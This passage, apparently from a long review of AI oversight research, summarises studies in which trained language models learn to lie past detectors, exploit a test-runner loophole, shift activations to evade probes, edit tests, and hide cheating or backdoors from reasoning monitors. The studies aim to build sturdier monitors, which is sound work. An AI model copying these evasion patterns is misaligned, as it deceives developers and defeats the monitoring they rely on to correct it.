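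It also suggests that a strong detector helps by removing the reward for most lies and by leaving the reward model few examples from which to learn which lies go undetected. The better-informed reward model recognised about 55% of missed lies when the detector caught 70% of lies, but only about 35% when the detector caught 88%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this fully explains the change in the policy's rate of lying, which was much larger, from about 25% with the stronger detector to about 90% with the weaker one. GRPO may account for some of the increase, since it keeps reinforcing higher-scoring answers even when their lead is small.

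Another possible explanation for the gap between one third and 0.7 is that the policy exploited errors in the reward model unrelated to the detector. The fixed template at low β looks like ordinary reward hacking of this kind. But such errors wouldn't explain why the real detector, which did not score the lies during training, also missed them.

The detector may also have been worse at catching the policy's own lies from the start. Its true positive rate comes from lies that other models wrote on request. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by Cundy and Gleave, tested the detector on lies that Llama models told without being instructed to deceive. It flagged 9% of the lies from the 8-billion-weight model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-weight model. At *t* = 0.09, a lie would receive an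 average reward of 1.73, so the policy would gain by lying even if the misses were random. Many of these lies were subtle, and some revealed the awkward fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. The simulated labellers never judged such lies, so these lies could affect training only if the reward model also overrated them.

The gap is therefore good evidence that the detector's misses follow a pattern and that the trained policy's lies fit that pattern. It is less clear how much of this fit the policy learned during training and how much was already there in the way it naturally lied. The contrast with DPO suggests that exploration matters, because both methods used the same preferences. But the two methods also have different losses, and only GRPO uses a separate reward model, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of exploration.

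Training led to evasion but did not completely degrade the detector. Many of the lies from the policy trained with the 57% detector still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms.

### Models with up to 405 billion weights

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every policy moved about the same distance from its reference model. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of the smallest Llama model's answers and 14% of the largest's. This decline with model size was reliable only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, and they trained the largest model only once.

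With weaker detectors, larger reward models more strongly preferred undetected lies over the truth, so larger models did not become worse at exploiting the labels. But they also lied less to begin with, below 20% of the time for the largest model and around 80% for the smallest, and the KL penalty kept each policy near its starting point. In most of the set-ups analysed, the reward model's preference and the reference model's own lying rate predicted the final lying rate about equally well. This is a correlation across finished runs, so it can't establish why larger models did better, but it suggests that a large model that started out less honest could do much worse.

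In the follow-up, lying declined more gradually as the detector improved, with no abrupt switch near 70%. The researchers attribute this mainly to the different KL control and to training the reward model for two epochs instead of four. The 70% threshold is therefore specific to one training recipe and is not a general safety margin.

They also found that the original way of counting lies had missed many omissions. A museum's assistant, asked whether the collection was ready for a gala, talked about a new desk and left out that a prized Ming vase was probably counterfeit. For a policy trained with a 70% detector, GPT-4o classified 57.5% of answers as deceptive under the old instructions and 74% under new ones. A person reviewed the 33 answers where the two results differed and agreed with the result under the new instructions in 28.

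A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, drops the expert and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, including truthful ones. Cundy and Gleave warned that these false alarms give the policy more information about the detector. In their tests, lying rose again when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this rise, even with a poorly matched detector that flagged about half of the truthful answers.

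### Lies outside the dataset

Both studies used artificial lies about facts stated in the conversation, and every comparison paired a lie with a truthful answer. The simulated labellers followed a fixed rule and never had to weigh honesty against usefulness. The 2025 policies had at most 8 billion parameters and started from a model that its developer had already trained to be honest. The follow-up tested larger models, but they had also started from models with such training. Neither study tested models that reason at length before answering.

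A detector also needs training data that resembles the answers it will classify. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one on DolusChat's ready-made answers and applied it to answers written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When set to catch a high share of lies, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers. SOLiD sends each of those false alarms to an expert, which reduces the savings from using a detector.

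Research on lie detectors gives mixed reasons for confidence. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on 31 open models told to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. They warn that these results may not carry over to lies a model has learned through training. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained language models to detect lies that other models had produced themselves. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, these detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to spot lies, and larger prompted models often did better.

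## Probes and AI judges that penalise cheating on code

Cundy and Gleave's lie detector was used only once, to label the training data. Developers can also run a detector on every answer a policy writes during reinforcement learning and deduct points from the answers it flags. Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using probes and judges as the *monitors* that flag answers. In most of their training runs, the policy was still cheating at the end.

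### A loophole in the test runner

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on programming problems from LeetCode. They used GRPO for 400 steps, with 16 problems at a time and 16 answers to each. The model answered without written reasoning, and about 20% of its answers were correct before training. A program received a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests.

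The instructions for each problem mentioned the name of the function that would run the tests. If the model's program defined a function with that name, it replaced the real one, and the program could pass without solving the problem. Nobody told the model about this loophole or trained it to cheat beforehand. Wong, Engels and Nanda ran each experiment with ten random seeds, which changed the order of the training problems. Without a monitor, all ten runs ended with more cheating answers than correct ones.

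The probe read activations from layer 22 of the model's 36 layers. The researchers had fitted it to examples of deception unrelated to these problems. Unlike Cundy and Gleave's detector, it read the activations of the policy being trained. The judge was Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, which scored each answer from 0 to 10. Its instructions described cheating in general terms without mentioning the loophole. An answer that either monitor flagged lost 3 points, as much as a correct solution earned.

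The researchers simulated monitors with purely random errors by reversing a random share of the true labels. The table compares two of these with the real monitors, whose rates were measured on programs held out from training. The last column is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Monitor | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Difference between the two rates |
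|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 76 | 51 | 10 | 41 |
| Judge | 86 | 67 | 4 | 64 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90 | 90 | 10 | 80 |

Most of the runs with a real monitor ended in cheating. The researchers then closed the loophole and tested how well the trained models could program. Models trained with the judge did slightly better than the original model, and those trained with the probe did slightly worse. Both did far worse than a model trained without the loophole.

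### When cheating pays

A policy can learn to exploit a monitor's systematic errors, which form a blind spot, but not its random errors. Against the simulated monitors, then, only which behaviour earns more reward on average matters.

A cheating program that escapes detection earns 3.5. Against the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, cheating earns on average

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

By the time cheating began to spread, the model was solving about 35% of the problems honestly. The monitor also wrongly penalised 10% of honest attempts, which therefore earned on average

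0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honest attempts earned more, so training should have favoured them. With the 70% monitor, the same calculation gives

3.5 − 0.7 × 3 = 1.4 for cheating, and

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.65 for honest attempts.

Cheating now earns more than twice as much, so the calculation predicts that this monitor would not prevent it. Wong, Engels and Nanda report that both simulated monitors matched or outperformed the real ones. That result is compatible with the prediction for the 70% monitor. Most runs with the real monitors ended in cheating, so a simulated monitor could match them without preventing it. The calculation is also approximate, because it uses one success rate for every problem, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same problem. Even with the 70% monitor, honesty earns more on problems that the model solves more than 60% of the time.

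The same reasoning gives a general condition. If the penalty is *P* and the model solves a share *s* of the problems, honest attempts earn more than cheating when

*P* · (true positive rate − false positive rate) > 3 · (1 − *s*).

The difference between the two rates measures how informative the monitor's verdicts are. *Checking the Checkers* explains that random errors in a reward scale the training signal by this difference. With *P* = 3 and *s* = 0.35, the difference has to exceed 65 percentage points. Of the four monitors in the table, only the simulated one with 90% accuracy does. The judge just misses, and the probe and the 70% monitor fall well short.

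The probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the policy learned to exploit its errors. The probe missed about half of the cheating programs from the start, so cheating would have increased the policy's reward even if those misses had been random. The judge provides better evidence. Its two rates differed by 64 points before training, compared with 40 for the 70% monitor, yet it did no better than that monitor. In the three runs the researchers examined most closely, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 points during training.

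### Errors that a policy can learn

The simulated monitors differ from the real ones in more than how random their errors are, so a fairer test would start with a perfect checker and add one kind of error at a time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) did this with two small models that learned to add and subtract decimal numbers. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. The same happened when the checker wrongly failed correct answers written in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

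Systematic false passes did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close to the right one, it was soon passing almost every wrong answer, so the models stopped improving. In other runs, the checker passed any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it and mostly kept doing the arithmetic correctly, although their accuracy levelled off too early. When it was "python", they wrote something that looked like code and made up its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

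A checker's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer could make accuracy collapse, whereas one that accepted them on both sides made more errors but only stalled learning. Egashira and colleagues could control the errors this precisely because their task was simple arithmetic, and real monitors' errors are less regular.

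Two other papers support the distinction. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that noisy but still informative rewards mainly affect how fast a model learns. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studied monitors that flag some kinds of cheating and never flag others. Penalising the flagged kinds left policies that cheated at a high rate in the ways the monitor could not detect. Those undetected kinds are like the nine bad behaviours that always pass the check in the earlier example of 1,000.

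### Changing the answer or changing the activations

Wong, Engels and Nanda distinguish two ways for a policy to evade a probe. In *semantic evasion*, the policy writes cheating answers that the probe would have misclassified even before training. In *representation evasion*, training changes the policy's activations so that the probe gives the same text a lower score.

To separate the two, the researchers fed the trained model's answers into the original model and applied the probe there. A low score on the original model's activations indicates semantic evasion. *Representation drift* is the score on the trained model's activations minus the score on the original model's. It averaged −0.24 in the runs that penalised answers flagged by the ordinary probe. With that much drift, a cheating program that would score 0.60 on the original model scores 0.36 on the trained one, below the probe's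 threshold of 0.48.

In every run with this penalty, the policy began with semantic evasion, cheating in ways the probe already missed. Its activations shifted only after cheating had become its main behaviour. Someone who examined only the finished model would find both kinds of evasion but could not tell which came first.

Representation evasion is the more worrying of the two because it may also disable other tools that read a model's activations, without leaving any sign in the model's answers. The policy never received the probe's gradient, so a penalty in the reward was enough to cause the evasion. The drift was largest in the layer that the probe read, with some in layer 18. The scores of similar probes in layers 9, 27 and 35, which were not used in the reward, did not fall this way.

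Training that rewards cheating may change how a model represents cheating, with or without a probe. This could account for part of the drift, but it can't explain the drift in one run where the policy never cheated. In that run, the researchers had set the probe's threshold so low that it initially flagged about 60% of the answers, all of them false alarms. By the end of training it flagged almost none, and the drift had reached −0.2.

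This drift made the probe more accurate on the policy's own honest answers. But when the researchers then tested the probe on a held-out set of cheating programs, the share it caught had fallen from 89% to 48%. A developer watching this run would have seen an honest model and fewer alarms while the probe was getting worse at detecting cheating. This is a single run, but it shows why developers need to retest a monitor after training even if nothing seems to have gone wrong.

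### A probe fitted to the cheating itself

A probe fitted to examples of the actual cheating should start with fewer misses for a policy to exploit. The researchers collected programs from the first three runs without a monitor and fitted a new probe to them. On held-out programs, it was 94% accurate and caught 92% of the cheating.

They then repeated those three runs with the new probe as a penalty. None ended in cheating, and the representation drift was zero. They also did seven runs with new seeds, which mainly changed the order in which the model saw the problems. The probe still suppressed cheating in these runs, but the drift averaged −0.32, at least as large as with the ordinary probe.

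This makes the approach hard to use. A developer would have to let the training run fail, fit a probe to the result and then repeat the run exactly, which would cost too much for a large model. The test also favoured the probe, because some of the training problems were in the data used to fit it.

### Evasion that carries over to other judges

The policy also learned styles of answer that the judge tended to misjudge. To identify them, Wong, Engels and Nanda had a language model list features of the cheating programs, then measured whether the judge was more or less accurate when each feature was present. Of the 70 features they tested, 37 had a statistically significant link to the judge's accuracy, when chance alone would produce three or four. Each link was weak, so no single feature explains the judge's failure. Several features linked to missed cheating were much more common than in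 runs without a monitor, and one rose from 5% to 29% of the cheating programs.

Some of this evasion also worked on judges that were not used in training. The researchers gave three other models programs from the first three runs with the Qwen judge. The table shows how far each judge's accuracy fell, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper gives them.

| Judge | Used in training | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
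|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 34 (19 to 50) |
| Kimi K2.5 | No | 33 (14 to 51) |
| GLM 5.1 | No | 30 (12 to 48) |

The intervals are wide because there were only three runs, but every interval excludes zero. The four judges come from different companies, so their shared weaknesses probably arise from how language models read code or from the identical instructions they were given. Wong, Engels and Nanda suggest that stronger judges or better instructions might reduce the effect. Until someone shows that they do, a developer who trains against one judge should not treat a second judge as an independent test.

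More capable judges generally stayed more reliable during training, although this did not show in their accuracy beforehand. GLM 5.1 was 85% accurate on the held-out programs and the Qwen judge was 86% accurate, but models trained with GLM as the monitor later solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen. Letting the judge reason before answering improved Qwen's accuracy at the end of training but lowered GLM's.

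### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

Wong, Engels and Nanda compared three ways to apply the same monitor, which differ in how much they reveal about its scores. A *proportional* penalty grows with the monitor's score, so if the full penalty is 3 points, an answer that scores 0.6 loses 1.8. A *threshold* penalty subtracts the full 3 points from every answer that scores above the threshold and nothing from the rest. *Discarding*, which the paper calls screening, removes flagged answers from the comparison with other answers to the same problem, so the model isn't trained on them.

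The proportional penalty gives the policy the most information about the score. Every reduction of 0.1 in the score earns the policy another 0.3 points, even if the answer was never close to the threshold. A threshold penalty rewards only changes that turn a flagged answer into an unflagged one. Discarding flagged answers does not directly reward the policy for producing an answer just below the threshold instead of one just above it, because training never compares the two.

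To compare these methods, the researchers divided the average size of the penalty by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, before cheating emerged. When this ratio was higher, fewer runs ended in cheating or useless answers (correlation −0.65), but the probe's scores also drifted further down (−0.24). The second correlation is weak but statistically significant. Halving the penalty to 1.5 points, or setting the threshold so high that the probe rarely flagged anything, did not prevent cheating at all.

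The condition derived earlier shows why a light penalty fails. With a 35% success rate and a penalty of 1.5 points, cheating would score 2.0 points even under a perfect monitor, compared with 1.55 for an honest attempt. A penalty of 6 points would make cheating score lower than an honest attempt with any of the four monitors in the first table, provided their errors were random.

Such a heavy penalty caused a different failure when the researchers combined it with proportional scoring. In 40% of these runs, the final policy gave almost no correct answers and mostly wrote short programs that made no attempt at the problem. The probe gave these programs very low scores, so they lost few points and still earned the 0.5 for compiling. A serious attempt that failed the tests could lose far more if the probe gave it a moderate score. In the probe runs that collapsed this way, the drift averaged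 −0.62, more than twice its usual size.

Discarding the answers the probe flagged completely prevented representation drift, but the policy could still cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. With the judge, discarding flagged answers worked no better than penalising them.

Discarding cheating answers can fail even with a perfect monitor. The researchers used the true labels to remove every cheating answer from training, and four of the ten runs still ended in cheating. They counted a program as cheating only if it replaced the test function and also failed the real tests. Programs that replaced the function but solved the problem anyway stayed in training, as did programs that tried to cheat and failed, and replacing the function became more common. A penalty would have lowered the reward for cheating, whereas discarding only removed the examples. A monitor that also raises false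 alarms can work better here because it removes many of these borderline programs too.

### Easier problems

GRPO reinforces undetected cheating most strongly when honest attempts rarely succeed. Suppose the model writes 16 programs for a problem, all of them compile, and one cheats without being flagged. The cheat's advantage is 3.9 if none of the other programs solves the problem, 1.7 if three do, and 0.9 if eight do. Training therefore reinforces the same cheat more than four times as strongly on a problem the model never solves as on one it solves about half the time.

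Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this by replacing the training problems with easier ones, which raised the initial success rate from 20% to 49%. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on the easier problems ended in cheating, compared with all runs on the harder ones. Cheating also began about 70 steps later on average. Among the runs that cheated, models trained on the easier problems solved about 4 percentage points more of the test problems. Runs with a probe or judge also cheated less on the easier problems.

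To check whether the easier problems had only postponed the cheating, the researchers extended the runs without a monitor from 400 steps to 800, and the results barely changed. Using easier problems is a limited remedy, though, because developers often train a model to solve problems that it can't yet solve.

### Medical advice and biographies

All these experiments used the same small model and a loophole the researchers could label exactly. They tried their improvements on two other tasks with the same model, again with ten seeds. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more cheating, replaced the hardest questions with easier ones, and used either a stronger judge or a probe that discarded answers.

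In the medical task, the model answered patients' questions, each followed by a leading question that suggested a diagnosis. Half the suggestions were wrong. An answer earned 1 point if it matched a doctor's reference answer, and 0.5 if it was wrong but agreed with the patient. The model could always earn more by being right, but training still made it agree with wrong suggestions more often.

The ordinary probe did nothing to prevent this, and the ordinary judge helped somewhat. Compared with no monitor, the improved probe reduced the rate of agreement with wrong suggestions by 22 percentage points, and the improved judge reduced it by 23. Both brought the rate down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Medical performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not change with the judge.

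The improved medical probe was a poor detector by the usual measures. On held-out answers, it caught 75% of the bad ones but also flagged 48% of the good ones, for an overall accuracy of 61%. At its original threshold, it was 62% accurate but caught only 18% of the bad answers. Catching more bad answers was worth many more false alarms, partly because the improved method discarded wrongly flagged answers rather than penalising them.

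In the biography task, the model wrote a paragraph about a famous person. The reward combined the number of factual claims, the share that were true, and the writing quality. When the researchers doubled the weight on the number of claims, the model learned to invent facts. The share of true claims fell from 23% before training to 11%.

Neither ordinary monitor prevented this. The improved judge stopped the cheating completely, a reduction of 86 percentage points, and 32% of the model's claims were then true. Training without the extra weight on detail had raised that share to 49%, so the judge recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The improved probe reduced cheating by just 9 points. It had caught 68% of the invented biographies used to test it, but only about 30% of those the model wrote as cheating became more common.

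The abstract of an earlier version of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, said that better monitors reduced cheating from 70–100% to 0%. The November 2026 version claims only that some methods returned cheating to its level before training. It adds that no method fully prevented cheating without affecting performance, although the improved judge in the medical task came close.

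## Monitors that read a model's reasoning

The model in those coding experiments answered without written reasoning, but many newer language models first write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*. A second model can monitor this text for signs that the first is planning to cheat. Such a monitor isn't sound, because a model can cheat without writing down a plan. The monitor works only while the reasoning stays informative, and several kinds of training make the reasoning less informative.

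### Why the reasoning reveals plans

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards the final answer. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, explain why this tends to leave the reasoning readable. Training favours whatever reasoning leads to high-scoring answers, and because the model first learned from human writing, its most useful reasoning will probably be in ordinary language. The reasoning also influences what the model does next, so a model that has just written that it will skip the tests is more likely to write code that skips them.

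A monitor can still miss a plan in two ways. The text may leave out whatever determined the answer (a failure of *faithfulness*), or it may contain the plan in a form the monitor can't interpret (a failure of *legibility*). For example, a monitor that reads only English will miss a plan written in French that a bilingual monitor would catch. If no available monitor can predict the behaviour from the text, researchers can't be sure which failure occurred.

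*Monitorability* covers both. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call readable reasoning a unique opportunity for AI safety, but warn that monitoring it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

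### Catching a coding agent during training

Baker and his co-authors tested a monitor on OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model at the time, while the company was training that model on programming tasks. In each task, the model worked as an agent, reading and editing a codebase until its tests passed. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model that does not write a chain of thought. They instructed it to look for attempts to pass the tests without writing working code.

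During training, the agent found two general ways to avoid the tests, and both spread to nearly every task before the researchers repaired the software. These exploits left recognisable strings in the code, so they could later find them and count how many the monitor had caught. One version of the monitor read the agent's reasoning, actions and outputs, while the other read only the actions and outputs. The figures are percentages.

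| Monitor | First exploit caught | Second exploit caught | Both together | Flags confirmed by the string search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 40 | 80 | 60 | 81 |
| With the reasoning | 93 | 97 | 95 | 77 |

Reading the reasoning cut the share of missed cheats from 40% to 5%. The last column understates both monitors' precision, because the monitors also flagged kinds of cheating that the string search did not cover. The detection rates may overstate how much cheating the monitors catch, because they cover only two simple exploits that people had already found. Nobody knows how many other exploits both monitors missed. The researchers noticed few such cases but had not looked for them systematically.

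### Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward

In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced agent on tasks with a deliberate loophole. The agent could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. A solution counted as cheating if it passed the tests as the agent left them but failed at least one of the original tests. The monitor now read only the agent's reasoning, so that any change in the monitor's performance would reflect a change in that text.

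Without a penalty, the agent cheated more and more as training went on. By about halfway through, the monitor was catching almost all of the cheating, because the agent's intentions had become more explicit in its reasoning, not because anyone had improved the monitor.

The researchers then rewarded a solution only if it passed the tests and the agent's reasoning did not trigger the monitor. Throughout training, this agent produced more honest solutions and cheated less than the first one. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheats the monitor caught fell to almost zero. Its reasoning read like ordinary debugging, with no hint that it was about to cheat. OpenAI's summary, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), advises developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on the reasoning of their most advanced models.

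A simplified calculation shows how one reward can have both effects. Suppose an agent starts out making honest attempts 79% of the time, cheating openly 20% and cheating silently (without mentioning it) 1%. Honest attempts pass the tests 40% of the time, and cheating always passes. The monitor catches 95% of open cheating and no silent cheating, and it raises no false alarms. In each round of training, each behaviour's share of attempts grows or shrinks in proportion to its average reward. All figures except the training round numbers are percentages.

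| Round | Cheating without the penalty | Share of it flagged | Cheating with the penalty | Share of it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 90 | 21 | 90 |
| 1 | 40 | 90 | 6 | 48 |
| 2 | 62 | 90 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 81 | 90 | 17 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 96 | 90 | 55 | 0 |

With the penalty, an open cheat earns 0.05 on average, an honest attempt 0.4 and a silent cheat 1. The first round therefore removes most of the open cheating, and the agent improves. After that, silent cheating grows because it earns the most. By the fifth round, the penalised agent cheats less overall than the agent without the penalty, but 55% of its attempts are undetected cheats, compared with about 9% for the other agent. If honest attempts always succeeded, silent cheating would have no advantage, which fits the earlier finding that easier problems reduce cheating.

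Baker and colleagues also used the monitor to filter finished answers. Each agent attempted a task until the monitor accepted a solution, up to 32 times. Early in training, the penalised agent produced more genuine solutions under this filter than the unpenalised agent, without cheating more often. About a quarter of the way through, the rate of cheating among the penalised agent's accepted solutions began to climb quickly, while the unpenalised agent's rate stayed low. The filter's drawback was that, by the middle of training, the unpenalised agent often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 tries.

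The researchers could see the turning point only because they had planted the loophole and could count the cheats without the monitor. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen fewer alarms and could not have told whether the cheating had stopped.

The experiment made the cheating easy to hide. The monitor could not see the agent's actions, where the edited tests would have been obvious, and the cheat was simple enough to carry out without a written plan. Baker and his co-authors expect complex cheats to be harder to hide, at least until models can do more without written reasoning.

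### When the rewards for reasoning and output conflict

Other researchers had trained models under similar pressure and found that the models' reasoning stayed readable. In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) try to explain why the results differed. They divide the reward into a part that depends only on the output, such as passing the tests, and a part that depends only on the text of the reasoning, such as a monitor's penalty. The first part shapes the work the model does to reach its answer, while the second shapes only the words it writes as it reasons.

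The two parts are *in conflict* if any text describing the work that earns the output reward scores poorly. They were in conflict in OpenAI's experiment, where cheating earned the output reward and the text reward required the agent not to mention it. The agent could earn both rewards only by cheating without writing about it.

The parts are *orthogonal* if some text scores well and also describes the work accurately. A reward for writing in capital letters is an example, because a plan to cheat is just as easy to read in capitals. The parts are *aligned* if writing high-scoring text makes the model do better work, as when a grader rewards sound steps in a calculation and those steps lead to the right answer.

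Kaufmann and colleagues classified several pairs of rewards in advance and then trained models on them in two settings. In one, the model put a *backdoor*, a hidden weakness, into a program, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model followed a series of coin flips and reported the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coins. A length penalty conflicted with the coin task because the model had to track every flip while keeping its reasoning short. It began to use abbreviations that obscured what it was tracking.

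As the classification predicted, monitorability dropped under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise, because the models tended to keep writing down what they were doing. Some earlier studies may have seen no concealment because their training was too weak to overcome this tendency.

The account implies that whether a penalty is safe depends on which behaviours the output reward encourages. If the agent in OpenAI's experiment had been unable to edit the tests or cheat in any other way, it would have had no cheating to hide, even with a penalty for mentioning it. To classify a penalty, a developer therefore has to know what the output reward encourages. Someone who knew every loophole could classify it confidently, but could also close the loopholes. Monitors are most useful against loopholes nobody knows about, where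 the classification is least certain.

### Training that scores only the output

Developers could try to avoid the conflict by leaving the reasoning out of the reward and training only against monitors that read the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 conference paper, shows two ways this training can still hide bad behaviour from a monitor that reads the reasoning.

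The first is generalisation. The same network writes the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe too. Baker and colleagues had already suggested that training outputs to comply with a company's usage policies could have this effect.

The second arises because each word a model writes depends on the words before it. Suppose the output looks safe 40% of the time when the reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut, and 80% of the time when it doesn't. If training rewards safe-looking outputs, reasoning that omits the shortcut receives twice as much reward on average. Reinforcement learning normally applies that reward to everything the model wrote, including the reasoning, so the model will mention the shortcut less often even though nobody graded the reasoning.

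Using separate networks for the reasoning and the output would block the first mechanism, and applying the output's reward only to the output's words would block the second. The paper tests a mitigation for each and reports a better combination of monitorability and task performance than with ordinary training.

Models can learn to conceal their exploits even when training does not penalize them for looking unsafe. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained small Qwen models on three tasks whose graders had known flaws: basic programming, hard mathematics, and translating theorems into Lean. On the mathematics and Lean tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning became much less accurate during training, although its verdict was not part of the reward. The models wrote what looked like a genuine attempt,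 often with correct steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the grader's flaw.

When Anwar and colleagues added the monitor's verdict to the reward, the monitor's accuracy fell further on all three tasks. The result on the programming task resembled OpenAI's. Cheating declined for about 400 steps, then returned once the model had learned to get it past the monitor.

The account by Kaufmann and colleagues, under which a reward that ignores the reasoning should do no harm, concerns cases in which the model needs its written reasoning to do the task. It therefore doesn't cover these findings, which seem to contradict it. The flawed mathematics grader accepted certain wrong answers to any problem, and a model that has learned this doesn't need to reason about it. The written reasoning can then stop matching the behaviour without lowering the reward. *Do models say what they learn?* describes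 a similar case, in which a model with 7 billion weights learned through reinforcement learning to decide loan applications entirely on attributes such as nationality or gender, but rarely mentioned these attributes in its reasoning.

The evidence is mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can make reasoning more monitorable as a side effect. Whether a given run helps or hurts monitorability probably depends on whether the model needs to reason in writing to produce the rewarded behaviour.

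### Training against two monitors

A model that can get past a monitor of its reasoning may still struggle to get past another monitor that reads its output. Anthropic tested this in *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*. Its researchers gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 programming tasks that included a harmful side task of inserting a backdoor, and trained it to avoid detection.

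The model succeeded against either monitor alone. It got blatant backdoors accepted as harmless when only its reasoning was monitored, and it wrote backdoors too sophisticated for the monitor to spot when only its output was monitored. When it had to satisfy both monitors, reasoning no longer helped it with the side task, because a well-hidden backdoor required planning and the model could not plan one without revealing it.

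The result is compatible with OpenAI's, since the monitor that failed in OpenAI's experiment read only the reasoning, and the cheat required little thought. The result also supports the idea that difficult misbehaviour is harder to hide. The researchers concluded that subtle harmful reasoning was very unlikely to emerge in models of that time without deliberate training, since even deliberate training had failed to produce it. But Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025, and newer models can solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

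### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Training can also make a model's reasoning more informative about its output, and Anwar and colleagues propose a reward for this. The reward requires no monitor and no labels for dishonest answers. It is meant to increase the *mutual information* between reasoning and output, which measures how much an observer who knows the question can learn about one from the other.

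To estimate it, they use the group of answers that GRPO already generates for each question. For a question *x*, reasoning *z* and output *o*, the estimate is

*I* = log π(*o* | *z*, *x*) − log [average of π(*o* | *z*<sub>*k*</sub>, *x*)],

where π is the probability the model gives to the output, and the average runs over the reasoning in every answer *z*<sub>*k*</sub> in the group. Suppose there are 16 answers. If an output has a probability of 0.5 after its own reasoning and 0.01 after each of the other 15, the average is about 0.041 and *I* is about 2.5. If the output is equally likely after all 16, *I* is 0, because the reasoning made no difference. (In training, they also adjust for the length of the output and cap the reward.)

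They prove that a monitor can gain from reading the reasoning only if this information is above zero. Information above zero doesn't guarantee a gain, however. For example, a chain of thought may reveal exactly which variable names a program will use without revealing whether the program cheats.

With this reward added, the monitor stayed accurate on the programming and mathematics tasks even though its verdict was still part of the reward. Cheating faded on the programming task and never appeared on the mathematics task. On the Lean task, cheating became less common but did not disappear, and the link between information and monitor accuracy was weak from the start.

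The same reward repaired reasoning that had already deteriorated. The researchers took one of the models that had cheated most in the programming experiments and trained it further to make its reasoning informative, while discouraging changes in its outputs. The monitor's accuracy recovered to about 79%, its level before any reinforcement learning. Cheating fell below its original level, although the new reward did not penalise it.

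A second repair involved reasoning that had lost information for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Developers often train models to think more briefly because long reasoning is expensive. When Anwar and colleagues did this to gpt-oss-120b, its median reasoning length fell from 886 *tokens* (words or parts of words) to 256 with no loss of accuracy on science questions. But a judge's score for whether the text contained the reasoning needed to reach the answer fell from 0.89 to 0.74. Further training with the new reward raised the score to 0.86, at a median length of 598 tokens. A setting that kept the median at 341 tokens raised the score only to 0.81.

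In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker and Anwar recommend adding such a stage to normal training, and report that it also helps monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning was never damaged. The method still optimises a proxy, so with enough training it could teach a model to copy its answer into its reasoning, which would score well but reveal nothing about how the model reached the answer. The researchers have not seen this happen, but most of their tests used small models or short training runs.

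### Reasoning graded by accident

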